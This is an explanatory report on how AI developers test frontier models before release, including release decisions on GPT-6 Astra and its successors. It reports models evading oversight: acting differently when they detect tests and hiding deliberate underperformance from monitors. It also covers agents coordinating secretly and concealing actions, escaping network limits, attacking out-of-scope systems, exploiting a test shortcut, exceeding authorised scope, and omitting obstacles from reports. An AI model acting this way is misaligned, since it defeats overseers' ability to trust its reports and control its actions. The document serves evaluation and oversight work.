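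The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which they think engineers can fix. OpenAI's summary describes the GPT-5.4 predictions as pre-registered. According to the paper, the researchers finalized them before looking at the results, but they had already updated their method after the model's release.

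Replaying past conversations is no use for the rarest dangers. OpenAI says that it can't expect to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Attackers may also behave quite differently from the people whose conversations are replayed.

Outsiders don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can replay those in WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data. An independent tester could therefore roughly check a developer's forecast.

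### When the grader is wrong

All these rates depend on a person or program deciding what counts as a failure. When failures are rare, most of the answers that even a good grader flags can be false alarms. Suppose 100 of the tutor's 100,000 answers break the rules. The grader catches 90 of them but also wrongly flags 0.5% of the good answers, which adds about 500 false alarms. The company would report a failure rate of 0.59% when the true rate is 0.1%.

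It could correct the figure if it knew the grader's error rates:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (share of failures caught − false alarm rate).

With the numbers above, this gives (0.0059 − 0.005) / (0.9 − 0.005), or 0.1%. But if the company thought the false alarm rate was 0.4% instead of 0.5%, the estimate would be 0.2%, twice the true rate. Having people read the flagged answers is safer, and it is feasible when there are only 34.

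Missed failures are harder to estimate because nobody has flagged them. Suppose reviewers read 300 of the 54,184 unflagged tasks from GPT-6 Astra's simulation and find nothing wrong. By the rule of three, the miss rate could still be as high as 1%, or about 540 tasks, far more than the 34 that the monitor flagged. Reviewers would do better to focus on the tasks where serious misbehaviour is most likely, though they would then need to adjust the estimate for how they chose those tasks.

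A null result is also weaker if graders miss some failures. If the graders in Anthropic's bounty had recognised only 90% of real universal jailbreaks, the bound would rise from 3/183 to 3/(0.9 × 183), or about 1.8%.

Comparisons between two models are usually safer, because the same grader makes similar mistakes on both. That may not hold for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's monitor judged the Codex tasks from the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than its predecessor's does. So some of the drop from 73 flags to 34 could come from failures the monitor missed. Missed failures could explain the whole drop only if the share of failures the monitor caught was less than half as large for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. That seems a large difference, but OpenAI could check it by having people review the actions in a sample of tasks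 without relying on the reasoning.

OpenAI's check against real conversations can't detect this kind of error because it uses the same grader before and after launch. If the grader always misses a type of failure, both figures will omit it and the forecast will look accurate.

### From a failure rate to a risk

A company needs more than a failure rate to estimate a risk. An app that reveals television plots every time somebody asks has a failure rate of 100% but harms nobody. The company also has to know how many people will try to misuse the model, what other obstacles they face and how bad the result would be. It can then multiply the failure rate by estimates of these, as in this invented example for a dangerous biological task.

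| Quantity | Invented value | Where an estimate could come from |
|---|---|---|
| People who seriously try in a year | 1,000 | Police and intelligence services, banned accounts |
| Share who get past the safeguards | 1.6% | Red teams and bounties |
| Extra chance of completing the task with the model's help | 0.4 percentage points | Uplift trials |
| Deaths if somebody completes it | 1,000 | Specialists in the threat |

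Multiplying the first three rows gives 1,000 × 0.016 × 0.004 = 0.064 extra completed attacks a year, or about one every 16 years. Multiplying that by the fourth row gives an average of 64 deaths a year.

Other barriers, such as obtaining materials and working with them successfully, can make the value in the third row very small. For example, the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit from AI.

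The example also assumes that each attacker has to find their own way past the safeguards. If the first to succeed publishes a method and the company doesn't block it, all 1,000 could get through, and the estimate rises from one extra attack every 16 years to four a year. Finding and blocking a published method quickly could therefore reduce the risk much more than a modest improvement in the original failure rate.

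If each of the four numbers could be three times too high or too low, the final figure could be wrong by a factor of 81 in either direction. The company should give the decision-makers a range and tell them which assumption would change the decision. Often this will be the number of people who try, which testing the model cannot reveal.

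## Check whether the test itself can be trusted

Two numbers in that calculation, the share of attackers who get past the safeguards and the extra help they get from the model, come from tests. A company can do the arithmetic correctly and still be badly wrong if the testers had only three days, worked on an old version, or saw only how the model behaves when it detects that it is being tested. Someone other than the testers should therefore review each report before the release decision. It makes sense to start with the dates and the version, which take a few minutes to check.

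### How long the testers had

According to miclchen in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the 2025 evaluation standard AEF-1 says that substantially novel systems often need at least 20 working days of testing, the same figure as in the EU Code of Practice.

miclchen also collected the access times that developers and evaluators had published up to April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so anyone who wants to rely on a single row should look up the original document. The table below takes its entries up to GPT-5.5 from that list. The entry for GPT-6 Astra comes from OpenAI's system card, and those for GPT-6.2 Astra come from Diario TI and SecureBio.

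| Model and release date | Outside evaluator | Time reported | Working days, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 3–9 September | 5 |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Mostly a single week | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | "15 days" or "three weeks" | 11 to 15 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | 15 |
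| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week | 5 at most |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | 3 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 2–9 April | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days | 3 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | AISI | 10–13 November | 4 |
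| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | SecureBio | 26 October–13 November | 15 |

None of these evaluators had 20 working days. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that in July 2026 some testers said they were getting far less time than before. They may be right. The table doesn't show a steady decline, but it leaves out many models because developers published no times for them.

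The number of days is also a poor measure of how much testing took place. Axios reports that outside researchers often share one connection to the model, with a cap on how much they can use it. A team that can send 1,000 requests a day for 15 days can send half as many in total as a team that can send 10,000 a day for three. A reviewer should ask for the number of days and the daily limit, and for a list of the tests the team planned but didn't finish. AISI, for example, ran out of time to finish testing how easily people can monitor GPT-6 Astra during long tasks, so it made no overall claim about that.

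Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. It received one version on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. miclchen notes that Apollo had less testing time than those dates suggest. In preliminary tests, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, meaning that the model didn't flagrantly pursue aims Anthropic hadn't intended. But the model often mentioned that it seemed to be in a test. According to a statement quoted in gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*, Apollo therefore expected to learn little about the model's alignment without many more experiments, which it expected to take a significant amount of time.

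gentic.news blames the model's awareness for leaving Apollo unable to do its job. The schedule was also to blame, since Apollo thought that more experiments could have helped. Decision-makers should record a result like this as "not assessed". A busy reader who sees Apollo's name next to the words "no egregious misalignment" could easily take it for a pass.

### Which version they tested

METR spent its week testing an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, a snapshot saved during training. If the developer then trains the model further, the released version may answer more questions correctly or refuse fewer requests. Apollo tested what OpenAI called, in its system card, a "near-final, representative version" of GPT-6 Astra. That is better, but readers have to trust OpenAI that the version was representative. The developer could check by running a sample of the evaluator's tests on both versions.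 If the results differ by more than chance would explain, the evaluator's findings may not apply to the released version.

The same model can get opposite results on a test under different safeguard settings. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra 60 questions about the practical knowledge someone would need to create a biological threat. A score of 80% would indicate concern. The model scored 63%, which looks safe, but it had refused many questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI used the higher figure, which was the cautious choice. The model's real knowledge probably lies between the two scores, and testing a helpful-only version, which is made to answer rather than refuse, could narrow the range.

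But a helpful-only version can score lower than the ordinary one. On a test of predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, the ordinary GPT-6 Astra scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version 0.35. OpenAI reported the higher score. Other developers could do the same without much extra work by testing both versions and using the more worrying result.

The product may also differ from one customer to the next. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for harmful actions that no user requested, but this monitoring doesn't cover one of the interfaces that other companies' software can use to access the model. For some requests through another interface, the monitoring system can send an alert but can't automatically pause the conversation. Evidence that the monitor works in ChatGPT therefore doesn't apply to every customer.

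Simple mistakes in setting up a test can go unnoticed as well. A configuration error left the GPT-5.5 repair unverified. OpenAI also misconfigured a set of medical tests for GPT-6 Astra and had to correct the scores 19 days after release. The medical scores probably wouldn't have changed the decision to release the model, but the same kind of mistake in a test of dangerous capability might.

A test can also target the wrong version of a piece of software. OpenAI's experts had GPT-6 Astra attack a widely used browser, and it succeeded after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public one, so the result didn't show whether the attack would work on the public version. They had the model try again on the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours.

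### Who chose, paid and could edit the evaluators

Naming an outside evaluator in a system card can make an evaluation look more independent than it was. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* asks people not to describe METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude as audits. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had no right to share its findings outside the companies. There was no formal expectation that the findings would inform the release decision, and METR lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation.

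Payment is the most obvious source of pressure. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many evaluators are small organisations that could easily come to depend on money from the companies they assess. METR relies on donations, but companies give it free tokens and access to their models. It says it discloses any conflict of interest it can't resolve.

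Evaluators funded by donations still depend on companies for access. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that companies give evaluators access voluntarily and that "you have to stay on their good side." Even a government body such as AISI, which doesn't need the companies' money, needs their permission to test an unreleased model. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may worry about getting less time with the next model, even if no one has threatened this.

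The choice of evaluator can also mislead. Microsoft's red team tested GPT-5 with more than 70 experts. There is no reason to doubt their skill, but miclchen notes that Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor, so its approval isn't independent evidence.

Outside testers may achieve little if the company still decides what counts as a failure. According to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, criticised the standard practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Having an outside team run the company's tests and apply the company's pass marks only partly fixes this.

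Each evaluator's report should therefore state who selected the evaluator, who paid for the work, who designed the tests, and whether the company could remove or delay anything. A company may have good reason to remove dangerous details, so a right to edit needn't discredit a report. Readers need to know that the right exists, whether the company used it, and roughly what it removed. They are most likely to notice undisclosed changes when the evaluator publishes its own account, as SecureBio did for GPT-6.2 Astra.

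A reviewer should also keep a copy of the system card as it stood at the time of the decision. Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings. Customers who read the card on launch day didn't have that warning, though OpenAI logged the change openly and its decision-makers may well have understood the point already.

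### What the model does when it recognises a test

In September 2026, Apollo reported low rates of misbehaviour for GPT-6 Astra. It concluded that these weren't substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction, because the model showed so much awareness of being tested and Apollo had so little time. At one high setting for reasoning effort, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, it did so in 50.6%.

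A pass is weaker evidence of good behaviour if the tutor can recognise tests, as an invented example shows. Suppose the tutor company thinks its new tutor is equally likely to respect its limits or not. A well-behaved tutor would pass the test 95% of the time and a badly behaved one 30% of the time, so a pass raises the chance that the tutor is well behaved from 50% to 76%. Now suppose that either kind of tutor recognises half of all tests and always passes those. A pass then raises the chance only to 60%. If the tutor recognises every test, the chance stays at 50%.

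Apollo could count only the cases in which the model stated its suspicion. Anthropic looked for unspoken suspicion in Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that the model openly showed awareness of a test about 13% of the time. Anthropic then found signals inside the model linked to fake or suspicious content and suppressed them. When it did, the model mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more.

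This is stronger evidence than a count of suspicious remarks, because Anthropic changed the suspected cause and observed the effect. The result was partly reassuring, because the model still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models when the signals were suppressed. Recognising tests therefore explained only part of its improvement. Few outside evaluators could repeat the experiment, since it requires access to the model's internals.

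More realistic tests can help too. When OpenAI replayed its employees' coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of them, well below Apollo's figures, though the tasks and settings differed. GPT-6 Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol after OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown such signs. Awareness that the models expressed therefore doesn't explain the improvement, but unspoken awareness still could.

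Bad results can also be harder to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested. AISI gave GPT-6 Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident, and the model sometimes attacked software projects that were not part of the task. It often considered whether the environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly identified the signs that it was. The attacks are much less worrying if the model makes them only when it correctly concludes that nothing is real. But AISI pointed out that in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before taking harmful actions. A model that behaves badly whenever it believes it is in a test is therefore still dangerous if it can be mistaken.

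GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing that it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did, according to the system card passages that thezvi quotes. Thezvi infers that, unless OpenAI changes course, future Astra models will always know when they are being tested. OpenAI's measurements don't establish this, or thezvi's guess that GPT-6.2 Astra deliberately underperformed in biology.

OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra could underperform on instruction. When told to do badly on a quiz about dangerous knowledge, the model lowered its score from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the answers the model got wrong on purpose. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate wrong answers. OpenAI concluded that if a model like Astra tried to underperform covertly, the company probably couldn't reliably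 catch it.

These tests show that GPT-6 Astra can hide deliberate underperformance when told to, but not that it does so unprompted. They greatly weaken the common reassurance that staff checked the model's reasoning and saw no sandbagging. A reviewer who is told this should ask how often the same check catches sandbagging that staff have requested. thezvi also wants developers to be more curious about scores that fall from one model to the next. That is sensible because an unexplained drop might come from sandbagging, a broken test or a real loss of ability.

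### Whether another team would find the same thing

A red team's findings depend on who is in it and what instructions it has, as Bengio and colleagues warned. In a recent example, four private red-teaming companies attacked GPT-6 Astra's safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks, which got the model to help with attacks on software, and OpenAI then added protections against them.

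OpenAI could use the model's reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules in its searches, while the private companies could see only which layer had blocked them. The companies may also have faced a stricter definition of success, because their jailbreaks had to get forbidden help without making the model much less capable. It is unclear from the system card whether OpenAI's own discoveries met that definition. A reviewer who saw only the companies' result would have been too optimistic about the safeguards, even though the result came from outsiders.

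The instructions given to the model matter at least as much. In AISI's simulated hacking challenges, GPT-6 Astra took malicious actions in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they explicitly ruled it out. A report that gave only one of these figures would mislead readers about how the model behaves. AISI also warned that it had tested only a narrow range of bad behaviour.

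Many safety tests send a model one prompt and record whether it refuses. In a paper of 13 November 2026, Anthropic argued that this may not reveal how the model behaves in real use. Business Standard describes the paper's example of a user who seeks help with a romance scam by claiming to want a partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question may look harmless, and only the whole conversation reveals the plan. Refusal rates can also mislead because a model that refuses every question about suicide would score high while failing people who need support.

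Anthropic recommends having a second AI model play the user and respond to each answer. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point. These simulated conversations are closer to how people behave, but they make tests harder to repeat because no two will be the same. A company could use them to look for problems and keep a fixed set of prompts for comparing versions. It would also need to run each simulated situation many times. If a model fails in one conversation out of five, a single run will miss the problem 80% of the time.

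The paper also warns about shortcuts that let a model pass a test without showing the ability or behaviour it is meant to measure. OpenAI found one in a biology test that asked models to pick out the proteins that would bind to a target. Each question had one right answer, which was meant to be hidden from the models, but some early versions of GPT-6 Astra worked it out from a label that the designers had left in the test environment. OpenAI noticed this by reading the transcripts, and scores alone wouldn't have revealed it. The released model scored zero on the test, which OpenAI is retiring.

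AI judges need the same scrutiny. According to Business Standard, Anthropic found that they may miss harmful information or give higher scores to long answers or to models from their own company. A judge might rate an answer as safe because it includes a warning, even though it also contains dangerous instructions. In a separate Anthropic test, published in August, an AI judge agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of safety research proposals. That figure shouldn't be used as an error rate for safety tests, because judging proposals is a different task from recognising harmful answers. Each company has to compare its own judge's ratings with people's on the kind of answers the judge will grade.

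The easiest way to check a test is to give a second team the model version, prompts, settings and grading rules, and ask it to repeat a sample of the work. If it can't get similar results, decision-makers should find out why before they use the original results.

### Whether the test could do harm

A trustworthy test must also stay inside its test environment. The difficult problems at the centre of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident in July 2026 came from ExploitGym, an academic set of hacking tasks. Hundreds of agents coordinated through a hidden message board, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. They also tried to hide what they had done, according to *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026).

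Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the real systems of other organisations. The earliest dated from April, so at least one had gone unrecognised for months. Anthropic attributed the incidents to a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, that had left test systems connected to the internet.

Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. At that rate, a company that carried out a million such runs would expect about 21 incidents. The risk was presumably concentrated in the runs with a live connection, which the average doesn't show. Before each series of tests, someone should try to reach the outside world from inside the test environment to confirm that it is impossible, rather than rely on a contractor's assurance.

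OpenAI changed both its precautions and its tests. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra describes stricter isolation, encrypted copies of the model, and monitoring of all the model's tool use inside the company, with staff on call who can stop the work. The model also had to pass alignment tests before employees could use it, and OpenAI restricted that use at first. Bensinger adds that OpenAI told two members of Congress it was developing "automated shutdown capabilities".

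OpenAI also wrote a new test based on what had gone wrong. Models were given extremely hard hacking problems, with a tempting shortcut planted in a system they weren't supposed to touch. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol seriously attacked the forbidden system in 55.4% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI cautions that the test covers only two planted systems and is little guide to how models behave on other tasks.

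Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, has argued that release to the public is "no longer the important barrier for harm", because a capable, misaligned model could cause harm during training or internal tests, Axios reports. The July incident supports his argument for harm that a model causes on its own. Release still matters a great deal for misuse, because most people who might want a model's help with a weapon can't get it until the model is on sale. A company therefore must also decide earlier whether it is safe to start testing, with less evidence than it will have at release.

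Stronger isolation can make tests less realistic. In AISI's hacking challenges, other AI models generated every network response, so no real system was within reach, but GPT-6 Astra sometimes detected mistakes in those responses. A company could run most of its tests in a sealed simulation like this and the rest on real software that is cut off from the internet, with someone watching who can stop the test.

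## Combine the evidence and decide

When a company decides whether to release a model, it may have a dozen reports on it, some reassuring and some not. It shouldn't average them, because they concern different questions. If the AI tutor resists every attack but rewrites essays unasked, its resistance to attacks doesn't help pupils who only wanted comments.

### Write out the argument for release

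The company can start from the conclusion it hopes to reach, such as "It is acceptable to sell this version of the tutor to schools with these safeguards", and ask what would have to be true for that conclusion to hold. The example below does this for the tutor, using invented results.

| What has to be true | Evidence | What would break it | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils can't get a passing essay out of it within ten hours | Two red teams failed on the launch version | One confirmed success | A better team might manage it |
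| It rarely rewrites essays unasked | It did so in 0.2% of replayed conversations, and the limit is 0.5% | Signs that it recognised the replay as a test | Pupils may use it differently this year |
| Staff can block a new trick within two days | They found and blocked a planted trick in a drill | Staff knew when the drill would happen | Pupils may share tricks privately |
| The tests describe the tutor that schools will get | The version numbers in all the reports match | A late change to the model or its filter | Some schools may use different settings |

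The table has no row on whether the tutor can write a good essay, because the company assumes it can. If teachers had shown that it couldn't, even with refusals off and good tools, the company wouldn't need the first row. It would still need the last row, because all the other evidence is about whichever version the testers had.

The company then removes one piece of evidence at a time and checks which parts of the argument are still supported. This can reveal that two protections depend on the same thing. Suppose the tutor's filter misses 5% of attempts to get an essay, and the system that detects suspicious accounts also misses 5%. About 1 in 400 attempts gets past both if their misses are independent, but 1 in 20 does if both rely on the same classifier and miss the same attempts.

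If the argument fails without one particular report, someone should check that report again before launch. The company also records the remaining doubts in the decision, along with who is responsible for each and what finding would reopen the question.

### Safety cases

Engineers call an argument of this kind a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The context matters because a good case for selling the filtered tutor to schools does not show that an unfiltered one is safe to sell to a publisher. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents them as one way for developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that it poses no unacceptable risk.

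A system card can list 50 results without explaining what they mean together. In a safety case, the developer has to explain the reasoning, so a reviewer can find any step that doesn't follow. But people who want to launch can write a persuasive case for almost anything. A company can guard against this by paying someone to write the best case against release and giving the decision-makers both cases.

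OpenAI published its early guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, on 28 September 2026, the day news broke that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. In them, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

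OpenAI had already asked for this kind of evidence in August. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), it kept its largest planned training run on hold while it used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour, check the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment (that the model acts as its developers intend). It restarted the large run on 28 August.

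OpenAI has since introduced safety cases but doesn't appear to have published a complete one for any release, so outsiders can't tell how closely these documents match what the September guidelines describe.

### OpenAI's staged reviews

OpenAI now makes several decisions before the one the public sees. The table is based on its post of 18 November and the longer account in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

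| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections | Evidence OpenAI wants before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | A sealed environment with no internet | Isolation and monitoring | Tests of alignment and of how easily monitors can spot misbehaviour |
| Use by employees | The internet, Slack, OpenAI's source code and internal systems | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring | More safety tests, automated attacks, a review of alerts from employees' use, and outside testing for the most capable models |
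| Use by customers | Whatever customers connect it to | Alignment, classifiers and investigation of suspicious accounts | OpenAI keeps monitoring after release |

At each stage, OpenAI asks whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and access. Letting employees use a model first shows how it behaves in real work before any customer has it. But according to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI regards the move to employees as a major change in risk, because the model's actions can then affect the systems OpenAI uses to build and run its models.

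The reviews also assume that the protections work as described. On 20 September, an agent in training got around the network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work didn't stop for two and a half hours. OpenAI's rule from August allows 30 minutes, though staff may have judged that it didn't cover this alert.

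OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of blocking. It also has a central control that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This control would have made little difference on 20 September if OpenAI spent most of the two and a half hours deciding whether to give the order.

### Five release decisions

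Five well-documented decisions show how developers have used their evidence.

| Model | Main finding | Decision | What is still unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic couldn't rule out dangerous help with biological weapons | Release with stronger safeguards | Whether any single result settled it |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | It could find and exploit serious software flaws | Access for selected organisations only | How much outside tests mattered |
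| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | It reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and its reasoning had become harder to monitor | Release, with advanced cyber work for vetted users only | How OpenAI weighed the loss of monitorability |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | It went beyond what users had authorised | No release | The failure rate and the pass mark |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Testers found weaker safeguards, and it left obstacles out of its reports | Release after repairs, with tighter access | Whether it did better than GPT-6.1 Astra on the points that stopped that model |

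The developer made the decision in all five cases. At OpenAI, the company's leadership decides. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision.

Anthropic had ruled out that earlier models crossed its capability threshold for chemical and biological weapons. It said it could no longer rule this out for Claude Opus 4, though it hadn't established that the model crossed the threshold. Capability tests therefore influenced the decision, as Anthropic acknowledged.

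The influence of outsiders is harder to judge. Apollo Research tested an early version of an Anthropic model, found that it schemed and deceived at high rates, and advised the company not to deploy it. Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version. Anthropic said that its own tests of early versions had shown much the same behavior, so it might have made the changes without Apollo's advice.

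Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because of what its own staff had seen the model do to real software. AISI's tests on simulated networks also pointed to a serious capability, but we can only infer that they influenced the decision. Limited access meant defenders could start fixing flaws before most attackers had a comparable tool. Anthropic also gained goodwill and probably customers from the arrangement, but that is no reason to think it invented the danger.

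Expert tests clearly mattered for GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the material might have been in the model's training data. It therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in the software that browsers such as Chrome use to run web pages' code. The model did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it successfully attacked a browser and went from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system.

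OpenAI concluded that the model was at the Critical level. It restricted advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and planned to introduce a programme for defenders later. It expected the safeguards to interfere with more legitimate work than it ultimately intended.

It is less clear how much the attacks on the safeguards affected the decision. On 1 September OpenAI wrote that it believed the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk, and that a new wave of internal red-teaming was still under way. When it released the model two days later, it said it had performed new rounds. OpenAI might have changed its mind if they had gone badly, but people find it harder to act on a bad result after publicly announcing the opposite conclusion.

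The release-day overview also reported that the model's written reasoning was less likely to contain incriminating information than its predecessor's. This weakens at least three parts of the case for release, because OpenAI used the reasoning to look for deliberate underperformance, to count misbehaviour in replayed tasks, and to monitor the model after launch.

OpenAI replied that the worst results came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to evade its monitors, and that the model violated restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also hadn't seen the model hide messages in ordinary-looking text. *GPT 6 Astra: The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, argues that it is unjustified to claim the model can't do this, and suggests that some of its apparently better behaviour may be a warning sign. Forkast reports that the researchers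 Tomek Korbak and Marcus Williams said publicly that they were deeply concerned about the decline. According to the same article, though, monitors that looked only at the model's actions worked better on GPT-6 Astra than on its predecessor. Such monitors would preserve some protection after launch, but they can't easily reveal whether the model gave a wrong answer on a test deliberately.

OpenAI stated this doubt publicly and released the model anyway. The release is defensible if the other layers are strong enough, but nobody outside the company can check how it reached that judgement.

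**GPT-6.1 Astra** is the only one of the five that the developer refused to release. OpenAI attributed the refusal to the model's behaviour in the company's own tests. Besides the problem with scope, CBS News quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying that the model fell short in "how it communicates back to the user about the type of work it's done". The two faults make each other worse, because a customer who can't trust a model's account of its work will struggle to notice when it has exceeded its scope.

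SecureBio reported a weak safeguard layer in GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI supplied an updated version, which SecureBio retested. OpenAI also found that the model resisted jailbreaks less well, and adjusted when it refuses high-risk requests. thezvi considers the jailbreak problem only partly mitigated. OpenAI planned to offer a version that refuses fewer cyber requests only to a smaller group that it approves separately.

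In most alignment tests GPT-6.2 did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appears to cover this in a section called "Blocker Deception". The fault resembles one of the two that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra seven weeks earlier. GPT-6.2 may have had the fault to a much lesser degree, or OpenAI may have accepted more of it this time. To tell which, a reader would need both models' rates and the limit OpenAI applied.

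GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released at the High level for AI self-improvement. OpenAI says one danger of such a model is that it could alter evaluation code or results that later decisions rely on. A company that uses this model to help test the next one therefore has another input to leave out when it checks whether its argument still holds.

### Which findings changed a decision

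Expert capability tests led the developers of Opus 4, Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra to add safeguards or restrict access. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra is the clearest documented case of outside testing leading to a repair. Internal alignment tests led to the only refusal.

No public challenge or demonstration is known to have influenced any of the five. Such evidence could still reach the decision, since OpenAI's risk assessments may draw on experience with deployed models, monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents. The Hugging Face break-in led to new controls and a new test for GPT-6 Astra. But that was a real incident involving OpenAI's own models, and a stranger's video would carry much less weight inside the company.

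One refusal in five cases is weak evidence of how often developers refuse to release a model, because companies may drop some models without outsiders hearing about it and can repair others before a refusal is needed. It still makes sense that refusals are rarer than restrictions. If a model is dangerous in the hands of attackers, the company can try to keep it away from them and sell it to everyone else. Restricting access does not solve the problem when a model exceeds its instructions, because it does so for vetted customers too.

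OpenAI may also have been more willing to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra because it was an update to a product the company already sold, so shelving it probably cost less than shelving GPT-6 Astra would have. The five cases can't show whether a developer would refuse to release a model if much more money depended on it.

### Who should decide

The developers' best argument for keeping the decision is that they know the most and can act fastest. When OpenAI warned in August 2026 that Astra might have reached the Critical level, it had come to that conclusion only the night before and was already pausing some of the work. A government agency would have struggled to move that quickly, especially if it first had to learn how the tests worked. David Sacks, an investor and former adviser to President Trump on AI, also thinks the companies themselves should manage safety risks. Trump has dismissed calls for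 stronger guardrails.

Critics reply that the companies evaluate their own models while competing for customers and investors. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra while raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, days before Anthropic's stock-market debut. There is no evidence that these pressures changed the safety decision, and OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra despite the same competition. But a company under that much pressure is poorly placed to be the only judge of its own evidence.

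California has taken the criticism to court. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", and that OpenAI's culture puts growth ahead of safety. These are one side's claims, and OpenAI can contest them.

Of the reforms, embedding evaluators has gone furthest. The four groups that OpenAI admitted in November can see unreleased versions, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the task. They can also talk to the staff responsible.

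| Evaluator | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether the safeguards would notice |
| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests |
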